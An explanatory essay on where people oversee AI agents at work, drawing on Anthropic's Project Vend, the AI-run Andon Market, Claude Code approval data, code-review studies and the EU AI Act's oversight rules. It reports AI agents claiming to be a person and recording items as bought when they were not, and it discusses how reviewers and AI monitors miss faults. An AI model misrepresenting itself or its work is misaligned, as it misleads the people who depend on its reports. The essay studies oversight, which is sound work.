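Claudius lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, but it brought them back within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person and said it would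 deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

Phase two used newer models and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Claudius still had no way to pay for purchases, so a person had to approve them. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on this phase, weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also put an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, above Claudius to impose discipline on it. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. Anthropic suspects the business became profitable in spite of Cash, which had the same weaknesses as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. A procedure written by people, which required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, helped more than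 Cash did.

People also had to catch legal errors. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

### From a refrigerator to a shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by Luna, a Claude-based agent. The founders gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the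 stock and sets the prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, says that its AI-run businesses, which include a café in Sweden that passed a labor inspection, have no human decision-makers. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs employs the two full-time workers in San Francisco and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends only on the AI's judgment. Petersson admits that the agents do better in simpler businesses. A similar agent took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

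The shop was losing money in September 2026, though its employees were satisfied, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of a shop with no customers. New shops often lose money in their first half-year, so the loss alone is weak evidence about AI, but Luna had forecast a profit within three months. The employees' satisfaction is also weak evidence about AI management in general, because their wages don't depend on whether Luna succeeds.

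In August, the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. Luna then gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). The reviewers could count the late shifts themselves, but they had no such record to check when Luna decided what the neighborhood would buy. One result was an order for too many candles, as described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

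## Where human judgment and oversight sit in each case

Across all the cases, as in Luna's shop, what the checker can see varies more than who formally decides.

| Case | Level AI took | Who decides | Who checks | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with an ERP system | Record-keeping and calculation | Plant manager | Plant manager | The figures and the plant itself |
| Coding agents | Most execution, some planning | Mostly the developer | Developer, a colleague or another AI | Code and test results, often more than anyone reads |
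| Greenfields analysis | Execution, plus a view on each judgment call | Analyst, formally | Analyst | The estimate and the agent's arguments, rarely the other option |
| Robin's drug search | Hypothesis, much of the design, analysis | Scientists | Scientists | How real cells respond |
| Riemann hypothesis | Execution, later some planning | Alpöge, increasingly with Claude | Proof-checking software and mathematicians | Whether every step is valid, not yet why the method works |
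| Ride-hailing | Matching, pricing, some suspensions | Software | Company staff, if the driver appeals | The driver's record, and whatever the company discloses |
| Warehouse picking | Sequence and pace of work | Software, using managers' targets | Supervisors | Scan times, but not why a picker was slow |
| Andon Market | Stock, prices, hiring | Luna | Andon Labs' staff | Attendance and sales, but not what customers will want |

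The table omits the economic models, exposure scores and employment records because none of them includes observations of people checking AI's work. AI took over planning tasks in both Robin's search and Andon Market, but Robin's scientists could test its proposals on cells, while Luna's supervisors at Andon Market had to wait for sales to judge its plans. So the level of the tasks AI takes over doesn't determine whether people can oversee it.

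People can work above the AI, setting goals and accepting results. They can work between its steps, checking output before the work continues. Or they can work below it, carrying out its decisions with a right of appeal. A ride-hailing company has people in all three positions. Executives set the software's aims, staff review suspensions, and drivers carry out its assignments.

### People above: setting goals and accepting results

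Oversight from above works when people have their own view of the goal and a test of the result that doesn't come from the AI. The accountant who wanted her script to find four known errors had such a test, though it didn't cover payments without an employee number.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people move towards this position as they get used to Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

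Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but many interruptions aren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32 percent of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17 percent of the time. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about three turns out of 100. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start.

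Claude also stops to consult the user, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time. This kind of prompt alerts a person to a judgment call, and the Greenfields analysts rarely got one. But the agent still decides which options to list.

The pattern is less reassuring at companies that build their own agents on Claude. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to find. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as steps increase. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, although Claude made these classifications and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

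This arrangement fails when the AI does the work and also supplies the person's view of the goal, as apparently happened with the analysts who followed the agent's lean 86 percent of the time. People do push back on plans, however. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Most single actions are harmless, and some rejected plans may have needed only one more detail, but a plan lets people compare what the agent is going to do with what they want.

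### People between: checking output inside the workflow

A person between the AI's steps needs enough time for each item and enough knowledge to recognize a fault. Repetition can undermine both.

For the same article, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

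The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers at work. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. But Willison, who wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior.

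Reviewing finished work takes longer than approving a command. Suppose an agent delivers 40 outputs a day, each takes 15 minutes to check properly, and the reviewer has five hours a day for review. Checking them all would take ten hours, so she can check a sample, skim everything, or delegate the first check to another AI.

Suppose also that 10 percent of the outputs, or four a day, are faulty, and that a full check finds 90 percent of faults. A skim takes seven and a half minutes and finds 40 percent. The AI checker flags some of the faulty outputs and 10 percent of the good ones. The reviewer then fully checks only the flagged outputs. These rates are invented.

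| What the reviewer does | Her time | Faulty outputs caught | Faulty outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 40 | 10 hours | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Checks 20 at random | 5 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Skims all 40 | 5 hours | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Delegates to an AI that flags 70% of faulty outputs | 1.6 hours | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Delegates to an AI that flags 30% of faulty outputs | 1.2 hours | 1.1 | 2.9 |

In the fourth row, for example, the AI flags 2.8 faulty outputs and 3.6 good ones. The reviewer checks these 6.4 outputs in 96 minutes and confirms 2.5 faults (2.8 × 0.9).

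Skimming catches more faults than sampling only if a skim finds more than 45 percent of them. If the reviewer caught faults at the rate Anthropic's testers did, about 3.5 of each day's four faulty outputs would get past her. Sampling also lets her estimate the agent's error rate, for example from nine faults in a week's 100 full checks, and stop using the agent if the rate rises. She can't estimate that rate from skimming unless she knows how many faults she misses.

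Delegating works best if the AI checker catches faults that the agent misses. That is less likely if both run on the same model, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did. The reviewer can use the time she saves to check a random sample of the outputs the AI didn't flag. That would reduce the number of faulty outputs that pass from 1.5 to about 1.0 with the better checker, and from 2.9 to 1.8 with the worse one.

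None of these methods will reliably reveal judgment calls, such as how to weight the farms in the Greenfields task.

### Review queues for AI-written code

Software teams already face this problem. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before the change joins the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

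| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company in effect sampled, skimmed and delegated at the same time. If the shares and the volume cover the same months, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39 = 1.67), and the number with no human review rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11 = 9). People therefore reviewed more pull requests carefully than before, but these made up a much smaller share of the total.

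The company did not reverse or repair a larger share of its changes after merging them. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or some faults may not have surfaced yet. This was one company with unlimited access to AI tools, so results may differ at other firms.

Public projects may have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that the share of merged AI-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the 14 percent rate for human-written ones by early 2026. But for 40.1 percent of AI-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Whether AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code, or less, depends on whether that developer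 counts as independent.

Other samples from GitHub also give conflicting results. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that people who did get involved often steered the agent instead of evaluating the code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) had found that people still did most of the reviewing, although bots made up 20.1 percent of reviewers on agents' pull requests, compared with 10.0 percent on human ones. Part of the difference may come from whether telling an agent to fix something counts as a review.

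AI-written code may also take longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's DORA research program on software delivery, describes developers spending the time they save writing code on verification. The software vendor Faros reports in *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* that pull requests grew 51.3 percent in size and 31.3 percent more of them merged without review. A larger number of pull requests could explain some of the second increase.

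Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review. They conclude that whether agents improve or harm software depends on how expert a team's reviewers are and how the team organizes review.

### People below: carrying out AI decisions

A right of appeal works when workers can find out why the software made a decision and someone has the power and time to reverse it. The EU's platform rules set out such a procedure for drivers and couriers. An appeal fails if the reviewer only confirms what the software flagged, as the Amsterdam court found in Uber's case.

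Appeals also miss mistakes that are too small or too widespread for one worker to notice. Suppose a poor estimate of travel times costs each of 10,000 drivers 50 cents a shift. No driver would appeal over 50 cents, but together they lose $5,000 each time they all work a shift. Finding the mistake requires someone who can see all the trips, such as an auditor or a union with access to the records. Workers also rarely appeal mistakes in their favor.

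People below the AI can sometimes see a problem before anyone else, such as a leaking bottle or a passenger who seems dangerous. Their refusal to do a task is a useful check only if it doesn't lower their rating.

### Whether AI is removing middle managers

Middle managers assign and check work, so cutting their jobs could also remove oversight. But announced cuts are weak evidence of what AI has changed. In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked each major part of the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15 percent by the end of March 2025. He presented this as a way to reduce bureaucracy, not as a result of AI. A unit with 100 managers and 1,000 individual contributors could reach the target by losing about 13 managers or by hiring 150 more individual contributors, so the target doesn't show how many managers left or whether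 software took over their tasks.

There is little measured evidence of how AI affects managers. The employment studies group workers by age or seniority, which doesn't isolate managers because many senior employees don't manage anyone. He et al. measured managers' own programming at their company. After 42 managers began using AI, they submitted about 86 percent more pull requests, compared with increases of 27 to 42 percent among engineers. Many of these managers had probably written little code before, so they may have started from a low base. The study shows that managers took on more execution, but not whether they managed less or whether the company kept as many of them.

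*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to whichever person or AI costs less after an allowance for risk. In this model, AI makes a flatter firm worthwhile if the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 front-line workers and each manager supervises ten people. It needs 100 supervisors, ten middle managers and one chief, or 111 managers. If it removed one layer, each manager would supervise about 32 people, and the firm would need 33 managers. In a 40-hour week, a manager's time per subordinate would fall from four hours to about an hour and a quarter. Xu and colleagues also expect each manager to supervise more people eventually, but in their model each manager supervises fewer at first.

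The firm would therefore need workers who require less supervision or AI that does some of the supervising. Banerjee and colleagues don't model how authority and accountability pass between people and AI, so their result can't show who would take over the missing managers' checking.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI that employers use to recruit people, evaluate them, or assign tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. Much algorithmic management could therefore qualify, but a coding agent usually would not.

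The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the developer can build them in or specify them for the organization that uses the system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior and override the system. A stop button or similar procedure must halt the system in a safe state.

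The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 adds duties for the organizations that use these systems. According to the European Commission's text, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

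Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. The reviewer with 40 outputs a day could have every power that Article 14 lists and still let two faulty outputs through. Article 26 requires that overseers get the "necessary support", which might include enough time to check, though this isn't explicit. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't guarantee that they will resist it.

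These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to National Law Review, they now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from December 2, 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from August 2, 2028.

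The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared. Employers therefore have about a year before the oversight rules apply to them, and little official guidance on how to comply.

### Safeguard or scapegoat

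The case for keeping people in approval roles depends partly on accountability. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They paid attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and they wanted someone to be clearly accountable for the change. The survey recorded what people said, not what they did, but the reasoning is sound. Someone who has to explain and maintain a change has a reason to reject it if they don't understand it. A person with the right to refuse can also object to a result that passes every test but harms the small farms.

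The objection is that the approver may take the blame without having had much control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its owners, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

The law could encourage this. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions. Another IAPP article describes teams that assume an organizational chart proves they have assigned oversight. A chart can identify whom to blame, but it doesn't show that this person had time to check anything.

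The review arithmetic supports the critics on one point, that whoever assigns one reviewer 40 outputs a day has more influence than the reviewer over how many faults pass, and so should share the responsibility. But removing the reviewer would let all four faulty outputs through unless something else caught them. It would also train no one to judge such work, a problem that already arises when firms hire fewer juniors.

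An organization can test whether its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones in their work queue, as Anthropic's vendor did. If they catch only one in seven, it could give each reviewer fewer outputs or have them review plans instead of single actions, then repeat the test.
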